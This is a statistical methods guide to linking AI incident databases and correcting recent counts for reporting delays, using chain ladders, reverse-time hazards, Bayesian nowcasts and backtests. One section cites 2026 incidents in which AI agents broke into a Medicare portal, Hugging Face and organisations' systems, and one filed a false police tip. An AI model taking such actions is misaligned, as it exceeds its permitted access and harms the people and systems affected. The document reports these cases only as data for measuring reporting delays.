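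In an example with invented word weights, one record has "robotaxi" (2), "ambulance" (3) and "Austin" (3), and another has "robotaxi" (2), "ambulance" (3) and "lawsuit" (3). They share two words, so their score is (4 + 9) ÷ 22, or 0.59. A third record, with "robotaxi" (2), "pedestrian" (3) and "Phoenix" (3), shares only one word with the Austin record and scores 4 ÷ 22, or 0.18. Allmendinger and colleagues set the threshold for clustering at 0.2, so the Austin and lawsuit records would go to the model together, without the Phoenix record. A low threshold suits this stage because the model can separate records that don't belong together but can't join records it doesn't receive together.

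Linkage and screening left 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 came only from AIM. AIM had labelled 9,218 items as incidents in the spring of 2026, so these steps removed a large part of them as duplicates, events without harm or incidents already in the other databases.

These totals do not show how much each pair of databases overlaps. The 2,872 includes incidents found only in the AIID, only in AIAAIC, in both, and in AIM and either of the other two. Estimating the number of unrecorded incidents from the overlap requires using the linked records to count each group separately.

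### Two kinds of error

Linking records can produce false matches, which join records of different incidents, and missed matches, which leave one incident recorded as two. Allmendinger and colleagues chose to risk missed matches by instructing the model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident."

The rechecking also makes false matches less likely and missed ones more likely, because the model rechecks only pairs it has labeled the same. Suppose it gets 10% of pairs wrong on each attempt, in both directions, and its errors are independent. It then matches records of different incidents only if it wrongly labels them the same on the first attempt and on at least one of the next two, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.19, or 1.9%. Records of the same incident have to pass the same test, so the chance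 of missing a true match rises slightly, from 10% to 10.9%. In practice a model will tend to repeat its mistakes, so rechecking would probably remove fewer false matches than this.

The 45-day window also causes missed matches, because an AIID record normally gives the date of the event and an AIM record gives the date of the news. In DISC, where both dates were known, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, so many pairs could fall outside the window. A shared article or the rechecking would still match some of them. The two records may also be worded differently, since AIM's summary is written in the first days of coverage and an AIID editor may write much later, with more facts.

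Pooling records that share an article can instead merge ones that should stay separate. An AIID editor can attach one article to both a campaign and an event within it, and a round-up article may cover several unrelated incidents. An analyst who copies the pooling step should check any records linked only by such an article.

Missed matches distort the overlap between two lists much more than their combined total. Suppose one list holds 400 incidents and another holds 300, with 120 in both, for a combined total of 580. If the linkage misses 30 of the 120 matches, the total rises to 610, an error of 5%, but the overlap falls to 90, an error of 25%. An estimate of all incidents, including unrecorded ones, that divides the product of the list sizes by the overlap will then be a third too high. A matching rule that works well for building a corpus can therefore work poorly for estimating how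 many incidents the corpus lacks.

### Auditing the links

Allmendinger and colleagues checked their model's labels, such as the type of risk and the company involved, against a human coder on 100 incidents and found close agreement. The check doesn't measure how often the linkage joined the wrong records or missed a match, so anyone who reuses the corpus to study overlaps should audit the links first.

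It is better to sample separately from the pairs that the linkage joined, the pairs that it compared and kept apart, and the plausible pairs that it never compared. The last group could be records that involve the same company and type of harm but lie more than 45 days apart. A simple random sample of pairs would contain almost no matches, because even 9,001 records form about 40 million pairs, and almost none of them describe the same incident. Two people should read each sampled pair, including the articles, without knowing whether the linkage joined it.

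Here is how an audit of the links between two lists might turn out, with invented figures:

| Pairs | Number | Sampled | Same incident in the sample | Implied number of true matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 500 | 100 | 96 | 480 |
| Compared and kept apart | 2,000 | 200 | 6 | 60 |
| Plausible but never compared | 20,000 | 400 | 1 | 50 |

About 20 of the 500 joined pairs are false matches, a rate of 4%. The linkage also missed 110 of the about 590 true matches, or 19%. The analyst should report both rates instead of a single accuracy figure, because the linkage classified 99.4% of the 22,500 pairs correctly even though it missed almost a fifth of the matches.

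Most of the audit's uncertainty is in the last row, where one match in a sample of 400 is consistent with anything from about 1 to about 280 matches among the 20,000 pairs. Extra reading time should go to that row, or to narrowing the group, for example by requiring the same city. Calculating the rates separately for each type of harm also helps, because two records of a crash are easy to match by place, day and vehicle, while two records of a deepfake scam may have little in common except the celebrity whose face the scammers used.

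Human readers will not always agree either. When Mengesha and colleagues asked people to judge whether records fitted a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, their average agreement was 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, it was 0.68. Only three people judged the vehicle records and four the chatbot records, and deciding whether two records match is a somewhat different task, but an auditor should still expect some pairs that nobody can settle. These pairs are best kept in a separate group. Calculating the overlap once with all of them counted as matches and once with none gives a range to use in later estimates.

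## Completing recent counts for reports that have not yet arrived

After merging duplicates and settling on a date for each incident, the analyst next corrects the latest counts for reporting delay with a nowcast, an estimate of how many incidents from a recent period will be on file once all the late reports have arrived. The calculation depends on how long reports usually take. Averaging the delays on file gives too short an estimate.

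### Why recorded delays look too short

Suppose an analyst copies a database on 31 December. An incident from 1 December appears in the copy only if someone reported it within 30 days, while an incident from the previous January can appear with a delay of up to eleven months. The average delay in the copy is therefore too short, because it includes quick reports from every month but slow reports only from the older months. Statisticians call this bias right truncation.

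Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate right truncation with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that group only if death followed in under 16 days, and one whose symptoms began on 31 March only if it followed in under five. The later patients would seem to have died faster even if the disease had not changed. Similarly, an analyst who compared the reporting delays of last year's AI incidents with this year's could wrongly conclude that the database had become quicker at recording incidents.

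Truncation is harder to deal with than censoring, the more familiar problem in which a study ends before everyone's outcome is known. A hospital can record that a patient has been on the ward for at least 12 days, but an AI incident has no database entry until its first report arrives, so nobody can record how long it has been waiting.

Ignoring right truncation can make estimated delays much too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an early-2020 estimate of COVID-19's mean incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after adjustment for right truncation. The unadjusted estimate implied that a 10-day quarantine would catch 99% of cases, while the adjusted one implied 14 days. The paper also cites a finding that ignoring right truncation can halve the estimated mean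 delay when an epidemic is growing fast and delays are long. Growth worsens the bias because a larger share of cases are recent, and their slow reports are still missing. Counts of AI incidents have also been growing.

### Working through a reporting triangle

Insurers met this problem long before epidemiologists did. A driver may crash in March and claim in November, so the company has to set money aside for crashes it hasn't heard about yet. Its actuaries arrange past claims in a table with a row for each period in which crashes occurred and a column for each length of time since then. Epidemiologists call the same table a reporting triangle.

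The triangle below uses invented figures for a database at the end of the fourth quarter. Each cell is the total number of incidents on file from that row's quarter, so the numbers grow from left to right.

| Quarter of incident | On file at the end of the quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 40 | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| Q2 | 50 | 75 | 90 | |
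| Q3 | 60 | 90 | | |
| Q4 | 70 | | | |

The analyst first calculates how much the counts grow from each column to the next, using only the quarters that have both figures. Q1, Q2 and Q3 had 40 + 50 + 60 = 150 incidents on file when they ended and 60 + 75 + 90 = 225 one quarter later, so the first development factor is 225 ÷ 150 = 1.5. The second factor uses only Q1 and Q2 and is (72 + 90) ÷ (60 + 75) = 1.2. The last uses only Q1 and is 80 ÷ 72, or about 1.11.

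Each quarter's latest count then gets multiplied by the factors for the steps it has still to take:

- Q1 has taken them all and stays at 80.
- Q2 becomes 90 × 1.11 = 100.
- Q3 becomes 90 × 1.2 × 1.11 = 120.
- Q4 becomes 70 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.11 = 140.

The latest counts on file are 80, 90, 90 and 70, a 22% fall in the fourth quarter. The completed counts are 80, 100, 120 and 140, a 17% rise in that quarter. Actuaries call this method of completing counts the chain ladder. It assumes that reports from every quarter arrive on the same schedule, which fails if, for example, a database gains an editor.

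With the same figures, a plain average of the delays on file is too low. The factors imply that 50% of a quarter's reports arrive before it ends, 25% in the next quarter, 15% in the one after and 10% in the one after that, for a mean delay of 0.85 quarters. But of the 330 incidents on file, 220 arrived within the quarter, 75 one quarter late, 27 two quarters late and 8 three quarters late, for a mean of 0.46. An analyst who concluded that two thirds of reports arrive within the quarter would divide the fourth quarter's 70 by two thirds and get 105 incidents, which is 25% too few.

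Another shortcut is to measure the delay only for incidents that the database added recently. In the example, 123 reports arrived during the fourth quarter: 70 from Q4, 30 from Q3, 15 from Q2 and 8 from Q1. Their mean delay is 0.68 quarters, which is still too short because earlier quarters had fewer incidents than the current one. When incidents are becoming rarer, this method overestimates the delay. Charniga and colleagues call this error dynamical bias. They recommend following incidents forward from the date they happened and adjusting for truncation, and they warn that adjusting for both truncation and dynamical bias can overcorrect.

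An analyst can fill in a triangle for the AI Incident Database (AIID) from its dated copies. Quarterly rows work well for incidents that editors could date only to the month. A cumulative count can fall when an editor merges duplicate records. The easiest solution is to apply the merges in the current database to the old copies before counting.

The last column is the weakest part of any triangle. Here the final factor depends on the eight reports that reached Q1 in its last step. Four reports instead of eight would have given a Q4 estimate of 133, and twelve would have given 147. The triangle also contains no information about reports that take longer than three quarters to arrive. If a fifth of all reports take longer than that, the true figure for Q4 is 175, but the table would look the same.

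### Delay as a probability

The chain ladder gives a single number with no margin of error, but statistical methods developed for AIDS data in the 1980s and 1990s supply one. Researchers then had severely truncated data, because many people learned they had HIV only when they developed AIDS, and diagnoses took time to reach health authorities. Brookmeyer and Damiano published methods for short-term projections of AIDS incidence in 1989, and such projections need corrected recent counts to start from. According to *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (2020), the standard reference on delayed reporting from this period is Lawless (1994).

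The central idea in this work is the reverse-time hazard. An ordinary hazard is the chance that something happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The reverse-time hazard at a delay of two quarters is the chance that a report took exactly two quarters, given that it took two or fewer. Seaman and colleagues explain that an analyst can estimate this without knowing anything about slower reports, by using only the periods old enough for a two-quarter delay to have shown up.

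| Delay | Reports with exactly this delay | Reports with this delay or less, from quarters old enough to show it | Reverse-time hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 8 | 80 | 0.100 |
| Two quarters | 27 | 162 | 0.167 |
| One quarter | 75 | 225 | 0.333 |

The share of reports that arrive within the quarter is the product of one minus each hazard, or 0.9 × 0.833 × 0.667 = 0.5. This matches the chain ladder, because each of these terms is one divided by the matching development factor. The method also gives a variance for the share, which is the share squared times the sum of D ÷ (M × (M − D)) over the three rows. D is the number of reports with exactly that row's delay (the third-to-last column of the table), and M is the number with that delay or less (the next column). The standard error here is about 0.035, which gives a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.57 for the share.

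Dividing 70 by each end gives between 124 and 163 incidents in the fourth quarter. This range covers only uncertainty about the delays. Chance also affects how many of the quarter's incidents were reported early and how many reports are still to come. If reports arrive independently, the full range is about 110 to 170. The lower end is below the third quarter's estimate of 120, so the data are consistent with a fall, though a rise is more likely.

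Some analysts fit a smooth curve to the delays, such as a Weibull, gamma or log-normal distribution. Kalbfleisch and Lawless used a Weibull curve for the time from infection to AIDS among people infected by blood transfusions, and Cox and Medley tried several curves for the time that AIDS diagnoses took to reach Britain's surveillance centre. A curve has only about two parameters, while the triangle needs a factor for every column, so a few unusual reports affect the curve less.

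Analysts usually fit the curve by choosing the one that makes the observed delays most probable, which they calculate by multiplying together the curve's height at each delay. With truncated data, they must first divide each height by the probability that the report would have arrived by the date of the analysis. A report that took five days then carries little information if the incident happened six days ago, because any report of it already on file must have arrived within six days. It carries much more if the incident happened two years ago. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* describes both methods for voluntary reports of drug side effects, which resemble AI incident reports in that nobody follows a fixed group from the start.

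A curve also gives an estimate beyond the longest delay on file, but it is least reliable there. Seaman and colleagues show that if the longest observable delay is a year, the data can establish only how delays shorter than a year are distributed. A curve in which 99% of reports arrive within a year and one in which 50% do can fit equally well. They warn in particular about delays that fall into two groups, such as the times to death of COVID-19 patients who die quickly and of those whom ventilators keep alive for a long time. AI incidents plausibly follow this pattern, with crashes reported quickly and wrongful benefit refusals reported slowly. A good fit to the quick group is no evidence of the size of the slow one. This is another reason to set a cutoff and state it in the result, as in "120 incidents that will be on file within a year".

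### Bayesian methods and small counts

The chain ladder works badly when counts are small, because it multiplies the current count by a factor. If one incident is on file and half of the reports have arrived, it gives an estimate of two, but if none is on file it gives zero, whatever the factor. Many types of AI harm have counts this small. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applied disease surveillance methods to the AIID, found 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles over 128 months, with none in 57% of the months.

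Bayesian nowcasts estimate the number of incidents and the delays together. In the usual structure, which the Bavarian study describes, one part of the model gives the expected number of cases on each day, and the other gives the probability of each delay up to a maximum, counting longer delays as the maximum. The model then gives a probability for each plausible total. For example, an analyst might expect two incidents a quarter based on earlier data, with half reported before the quarter ends. If no reports have arrived by the last day, the model still predicts an average of one late report, with a 63% chance of at least one.

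The Bavarian model builds on *Bayesian nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 outbreak in Germany, 2011* (Höhle and an der Heiden, 2014). To estimate how many patients a day were entering hospital with a severe kidney complication during that outbreak of a dangerous *E. coli* strain, Höhle and an der Heiden modelled the counts with a negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. They combined it with a prior distribution for the delays that accounts for right truncation.

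McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, added a link between the case counts of neighbouring weeks. A simple example from Seaman and colleagues shows why this helps. Suppose a study has seen 20 cases from the first of two periods, ten reported at once and ten a period late, and none from the second. Based on these delays alone, the analyst would estimate that half of reports are late. But if the analyst knows that the two periods had equal numbers of cases, then the second period's cases must all be late, so probably more than half of reports are late. Knowing roughly how many cases to expect improves the estimate of the delays as well as the totals.

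McGough and colleagues compared their method, NobBS, with Höhle and an der Heiden's on two diseases. For dengue in Puerto Rico, only 4% of cases reached the system in the week that symptoms began. The older method needed at least one early report, so it produced an estimate in only 55% of weeks, while NobBS produced one every week. In the weeks when both could run, the relative error was 0.46 for NobBS and 1.24 for the older method. NobBS's 95% intervals contained the true count 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the older method.

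For influenza-like illness in the United States, 82% of case reports arrived in the first week, and both methods tracked the totals closely. The older method's 95% intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true count. The NobBS intervals always contained it, so they were wider than necessary. Both results show why a nowcast's intervals need to be checked against past data.

Linking the counts in neighboring weeks makes sense for epidemics because one flu case causes others. One chatbot failure usually doesn't cause another, but AI use tends to change gradually, so some smoothing is still reasonable. Gradual change would be a poor assumption in the month when a company launches robotaxis in a new city.

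Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler method in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Their software, baselinenowcast, uses the chain ladder with an adjustment for empty cells. To measure uncertainty, it repeats the calculation as of earlier dates, compares each result with the reports that later arrived, and fits a negative binomial distribution to the errors. For German COVID-19 hospital admissions, its 95% intervals contained the true count 96% of the time. According to its CRAN page, the software accepts a plain table of incident dates, report dates and counts, which an analyst could extract from copies of the AIID.

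The data requirement is heavier, because by default the software uses a history three times as long as the maximum delay. With a two-year cutoff, it would use six years of records, in which a database with 0.6 vehicle incidents a month would have about 43. One solution is to use the delays of a larger group. Johnson and colleagues tested this by applying national delays to each age group. For children under five, the error score rose to 2.3 times its former level, mostly because the nowcasts were too high. These children's reports took 3.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 for people aged 35 to 59. An analyst who corrected deepfake counts with the average delay of all AI incidents would risk the same error.

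*Nowcast-It* computes the reverse-time hazard directly from a moving window of recent data, so there are no prior distributions to choose. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026) keeps the actuaries' triangle but adds a full probability model, so its prediction range accounts for both uncertainty in the factors and chance variation in claims still to come. It also gives advice for sparse triangles. *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives* distinguishes two kinds of model. One kind describes the total first and then divides it among the delays, which gives a probability for each possible total directly. The other describes each cell of the triangle.

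The choice between a Poisson and a negative binomial model depends on the type of harm. For monthly vehicle incidents, Abraham and colleagues found a variance only 1.2 times the mean, so a Poisson model, which assumes that the two are equal, is nearly right. For deepfakes, the variance was 1.85 times the mean even after they allowed for trend and media attention, so Poisson intervals would be about a quarter too narrow. One viral fake can prompt dozens of similar submissions, so reports do not arrive independently.

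### Measured delays in AI data

Three published figures on delays in AI incident data differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they measure the time between different pairs of dates.

| Measurement | Incidents covered | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Incidents in the three merged databases with a known start date | When the harm began | The date under which the database lists the incident | Median 117 days; middle half 5 to 485 days |
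| Abraham and colleagues, vehicles | 75 AIID incidents, July 2014 to February 2025 | Incident date | Report date | Mean 170 days |
| Abraham and colleagues, deepfakes | AIID incidents after 2021, up to September 2025 | Incident date | Report date | Median 1 day; mean 17 days |

The 117 days that Allmendinger and colleagues measured are probably closest to the time between the start of a harm and a news story about it, because about two thirds of their incidents come only from AIM. They do not measure the time until a record entered a database. The figure may also be somewhat too long, because they used the first day of the month or year when a start date was imprecise, which can add as much as a year to an incident's delay.

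The median delay was 23 times the lower quartile of five days, and the upper quartile of 485 days was about four times the median. In a log-normal distribution those two ratios would be equal. The difference suggests a mixture of events that the press covers at once and harms that build up for a year or more before anyone writes about them. A single curve will fit such a mixture badly.

The one-day median for deepfakes almost certainly measures the time to a news article rather than to an AIID entry, since even the Zhuzhou robotaxi crash took months to enter the database. Substitute incident dates may also have shortened some of the delays. The figure comes from a period of rapid growth, in which Abraham and colleagues counted 6.7 deepfake incidents a month from January 2023 to January 2025 and 13.2 a month over the next eight months. Their finding that 97.7% of incidents were on file within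 four months covers only the reports that had arrived by the time of the analysis, so it is too high.

They corrected the last four months of deepfake counts, capping the multiplier for the latest month at five. A multiplier of five means only a fifth of the reports have arrived. If half of all reports arrive within a day, about half or more of a completed month's reports should already be in, so the multiplier should not be much above two. The cap would matter only if the latest month had barely begun or the delays were much longer than the median suggests. They acknowledge that the capped correction will undercount recent incidents if the true delays have a longer tail.

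Neither figure from Abraham and colleagues is enough to complete the AIID's own counts, because an analyst also needs the time between the first article and the database entry.

### Checking the vehicle model

Abraham and colleagues also published a delay curve for autonomous vehicles, and readers can check it against their other figures. It is log-normal, meaning the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59.

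The median delay is the exponential of 2.84, or 17 days. The logarithm of six months (182.5 days) is 5.21, which is (5.21 − 2.84) / 2.59 = 0.91 standard deviations above the mean, so the curve implies that 82% of reports arrive within six months. It reaches 95% only after about 1,210 days, or 3.3 years. The paper applies its correction only to the last six months and describes that window as the 95th percentile of the observed delays, although by the curve 18% of reports would still be missing after six months.

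Part of the gap could come from excluding long delays. Before fitting, Abraham and colleagues removed every delay of more than five years, along with negative delays, in which the report is dated before the incident. On the curve, 3.6% of delays are longer than five years. Without those, 85% of reports arrive within six months and 95% within about 20 months. This narrows the gap but leaves most of it.

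The shape of the fitted curve could account for more of the difference, because the window comes from the delays themselves and the two can disagree if the curve fits poorly. Same-day reports are a likely cause of a poor fit. A delay of zero has no logarithm, so an analyst has to drop it or replace it with a small number, and the paper does not specify which method it used. Replacing zeros with, say, a tenth of a day would stretch the lower end of the curve. Because a log-normal curve is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, the upper end would stretch too, making the fitted tail longer than the real one.

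But the mean of 170 days is also hard to reconcile with a six-month window. If half of the delays are at most 17 days, another 45% are at most 183 days, and the last 5% are at most five years, the mean can be no higher than 0.5 × 17 + 0.45 × 183 + 0.05 × 1,826, or 182 days. It would be near 182 only if nearly every delay were at the top of its range. So the mean was probably calculated from a different set of delays than the window was, perhaps one that includes delays of over five years.

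The most plausible explanation is that some of the figures describe articles and others describe incidents. The 75 incidents have 565 reports, more than seven each on average. An article about a trial held three years after a crash has a delay of three years, even though the crash entered the record with the first article. If the mean and the curve cover all 565 reports while the window covers only the first report of each incident, all three could be correct. In that case the curve is the wrong one for completing incident counts, and six months may be long enough.

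If the curve does describe incidents, the six-month window leaves a step in the series. The table gives the multiplier that each month's count would need, with and without delays longer than five years.

| Age of the incidents | Share of reports in, full curve | Multiplier | Share in, delays over five years excluded | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59% | 1.71 | 61% | 1.65 |
| 3 months | 74% | 1.35 | 77% | 1.30 |
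| 6 months | 82% | 1.22 | 85% | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 88% | 1.13 | 91% | 1.09 |
| 24 months | 93% | 1.08 | 96% | 1.04 |

A count just inside the window would rise by about a fifth, while a slightly older one would not change. At the vehicle data's rate of about 0.6 incidents a month, leaving the older counts uncorrected omits roughly one incident over the eighteen months before the window, which hardly matters. For a list with 100 incidents a month and the same delays, it would omit about 150.

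Right truncation adds to the uncertainty. The paper's processing steps calculate the delays and then apply them, with no adjustment for slow reports that had not yet arrived. This bias should be smaller for vehicles than for deepfakes, because the vehicle series covers more than ten years and its monthly counts stayed nearly flat. To test which explanation is right, an analyst could take the AIID's vehicle incidents, keep only the earliest report of each, and refit the curve with the truncated likelihood, treating same-day reports as delays of between zero and one day.

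## Testing a delay correction when delays change

Every method for completing recent counts assumes that reports of new incidents arrive as fast as reports of old ones did. The reporting triangle gave 140 incidents for the fourth quarter because 70 were on file, and half of a quarter's reports had usually arrived by its end. Suppose the database gained an editor in October, and 70% of the fourth quarter's reports arrived by the end of the quarter. The true figure is then 70 ÷ 0.7 = 100, so the nowcast of 140 is 40% too high. It shows a 17% rise from the third quarter's 120 incidents, when the number fell by 17%.

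The nowcast divided by the true figure equals the share of reports that actually arrived early divided by the share the analyst assumed. Here that is 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, so the nowcast is 40% too high. If reporting slows down and only 35% arrive early, the true figure is 200 and the nowcast is 30% too low. The margin of error does little to account for such changes, because the analyst also calculates it from the old delays. The fourth-quarter range of 110 to 170 contains neither of the true figures, 100 and 200.

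The error isn't visible in the triangle at first. The first column runs 40, 50, 60, 70, and that apparent growth could come from more incidents or faster reporting. The error becomes detectable a quarter later, when the fourth quarter's count has grown to about 85 instead of the expected 105.

### What changes the delays

Some changes in delay do show up immediately, along a diagonal of the triangle. The latest diagonal, from the bottom left to the top right, holds the current count for each quarter. Subtracting the previous count in each row gives the reports added in the latest quarter, including 30 about Q3 and 15 about Q2. The factors of 1.5 and 1.2 would have predicted exactly those numbers three months earlier, so this diagonal is normal.

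Now suppose that the editors spent the fourth quarter clearing a backlog and that twice as many late reports arrived: 60 about Q3, 30 about Q2 and 16 about Q1. The chain ladder treats the burst as the normal pace, so its factors rise to 1.7, 1.31 and 1.22, and the fourth-quarter estimate rises from 140 to 191. If later reports about that quarter come in at the usual pace, the estimate is 36% too high. The analyst can leave the unusual diagonal out when calculating the factors, but it contains the only data on reports that take three quarters to arrive. Without it, the analyst can correct the count only for delays of up to two quarters, which gives 126.

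A lawsuit or an audit has a narrower effect. If an audit in the fourth quarter uncovers 24 forgotten incidents from the first quarter, one cell of the triangle rises from 80 to 104, and the fourth-quarter estimate rises to 182. This increase is an error only if no similar batch of old incidents will turn up for the later quarters. Where audits regularly uncover old harm, as with wrongly refused benefits, the larger estimate may be more accurate.

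| Change | Error if the analyst keeps the old delays | Mark in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Editors clear a backlog | Too high | The whole latest diagonal is heavy, and the next one is often light |
| Software starts collecting reports | Too high | The first column jumps, then those rows grow less than usual |
| A lawsuit or audit exposes old events | Too high, unless such exposures recur | One or two cells far from the first column jump |
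| A new legal deadline takes effect | Too high for the incidents it covers | The first column jumps from the start date, then those rows grow less than usual |
| Press interest surges | Too high if reporters reach new cases sooner; too low if submissions swamp the editors | A heavy first cell, or a light diagonal |

A jump in the first column can come from faster reporting, or from new software or a new law that brings in incidents the list would otherwise never have recorded. If the reporting share doubles while the delays stay the same, the first count and the nowcast both double, and the nowcast is right. Only the later growth of those rows distinguishes this case from faster reporting.

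An analyst can get some warning of changes in how quickly the AI Incident Database (AIID) adds records. The AIID links to its queue of pending submissions, so the analyst can record the queue's length each month and see a backlog build up or clear. Its blog also reports the number of newly added incidents, which rose from more than 60 in June and July 2025 (about 30 a month) to 148 in May, June and July 2026 (about 49 a month). These are diagonal totals, which combine incidents from different dates, so the analyst has to sort the additions by incident date to interpret them. If most of the extra records concern recent events, incidents may be increasing or reports may be arriving sooner. If most concern events from years ago, the editors have been catching up.

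### Incidents that surfaced late in 2026

Searches that several AI companies made of their own logs in 2026 show how abruptly delays can change. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The breach was public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) covered the government's announcement.

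This delay of about 97 days has three parts. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and about 14 more before the public knew. Better monitoring would shorten the first part, and a legal deadline might shorten the second. An analyst who records only the total can't tell which part has changed.

Anthropic's case in Philadelphia took nearly as long. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published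 two days later, describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, so some analysts would file the tip as a hazard.

One company's disclosure can also prompt others to search. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests, and within a day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and that the earliest incidents dated from April. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the case while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation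 group. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Matias and Zhang write that developers also found previously undisclosed incidents like the Hugging Face breach at other firms.

| Event | Happened | Affected party told | Public | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January 2026 | By 9 September | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
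| Earliest of the first three Claude intrusions | April | From 27 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | 10 September | By 24 September | About 97 days |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days |

A list copied on 30 June 2026 could not have included any of these events, although at least three had already happened. A chain ladder would have returned zero. By the end of September, the list would have had a large latest diagonal, with new records of events from January, April and June. Using that diagonal to calculate the development factors would probably make the next estimates too high, because a company that has just searched its whole archive has fewer old incidents left to find.

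Companies are also changing how they look for incidents and how they publish them. Anthropic plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and to publish standalone reports more often, in addition to the risk reports it issues every three to six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. Both changes should shorten delays, but old cases were still emerging a month later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two of its newly disclosed incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. As of December 2026, nobody can know how quickly the fourth quarter's incidents will surface, so it is more honest to publish two estimates, one based on the old delays and one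 on plausible shorter delays.

### Late reports under a legal deadline

Abraham and colleagues want regulators to require incident reports within 24 hours for the most serious cases and 15 days for the least serious. If companies obeyed such a rule, recent counts would be far easier to complete. Medical device reporting is a large test of whether companies meet deadlines like these. Manufacturers normally have 30 days after learning of a harmful event or malfunction to report it to the FDA.

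In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time between the two dates | Reports | Share |
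|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

According to BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That is true only if every report without a usable date was late. The study shows that 600,497 reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates, which is still a lot given that reporting on time is a long-standing legal duty.

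The spread of the delays matters more to an analyst than the 16%. Two thirds of the late reports came after more than six months, so the delays fall into a quick group and a slow one, which a single curve fits badly. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, so a change at one company could shift the delays of the whole list. Philips, for example, built up thousands of reports before it notified the FDA about breathing machines that it recalled in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In a triangle, the release of such a backlog would look like an audit that exposes old events. A few large developers also account for many AI incidents, so an AI list could be just as sensitive to one company.

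Delays also varied with the type of event and the class of device. Manufacturers were late with 7% of reports about deaths, 13% of those about injuries and 14% of those about malfunctions. Among reports with usable dates, the late share was 22.4% for the riskiest class of device and 6.9% for the least risky. The delay model that Abraham and colleagues fitted to AI incidents assumes that delay does not depend on severity. If AI reports, like device reports, are late less often for deaths than for malfunctions, applying one correction to all of them would overstate recent deaths and understate recent malfunctions.

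The study also leaves out any delay before the manufacturer learns of an event, which is when its clock starts, and it could not include reports that companies were still holding at the end of 2022. The Medicare breach shows how much time can pass before such a clock starts. If the FDA's 30-day rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the email of 10 September would have met the deadline, even though it came 83 days after the breach. Companies may also prefer not to start the clock. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting.

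### Backtesting on old copies

An analyst can backtest a correction by running it on old data to see how well it would have worked. The AIID suits this because its dated copies show what was on file on each date.

1. Choose a cutoff, such as one year, and a series of past dates, such as the end of each quarter.
2. For each date, build the triangle only from copies that existed by then, after applying today's merges of duplicate records to all of them.
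3. Nowcast the latest quarter from that triangle, with a 95% interval, using the same settings every time.
4. Look up how many incidents from that quarter were on file one year after it ended.
5. Record the error, and whether the interval contained the later count.

Using any later information in the second or third step invalidates the test. The most common mistake is to estimate the delays once from the full database and apply them to every past quarter, so that the corrections use data that wasn't available at the time.

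A backtest might produce the following results, with invented figures:

| Quarter | On file at its end | Nowcast | 95% interval | On file a year later | Error of the nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
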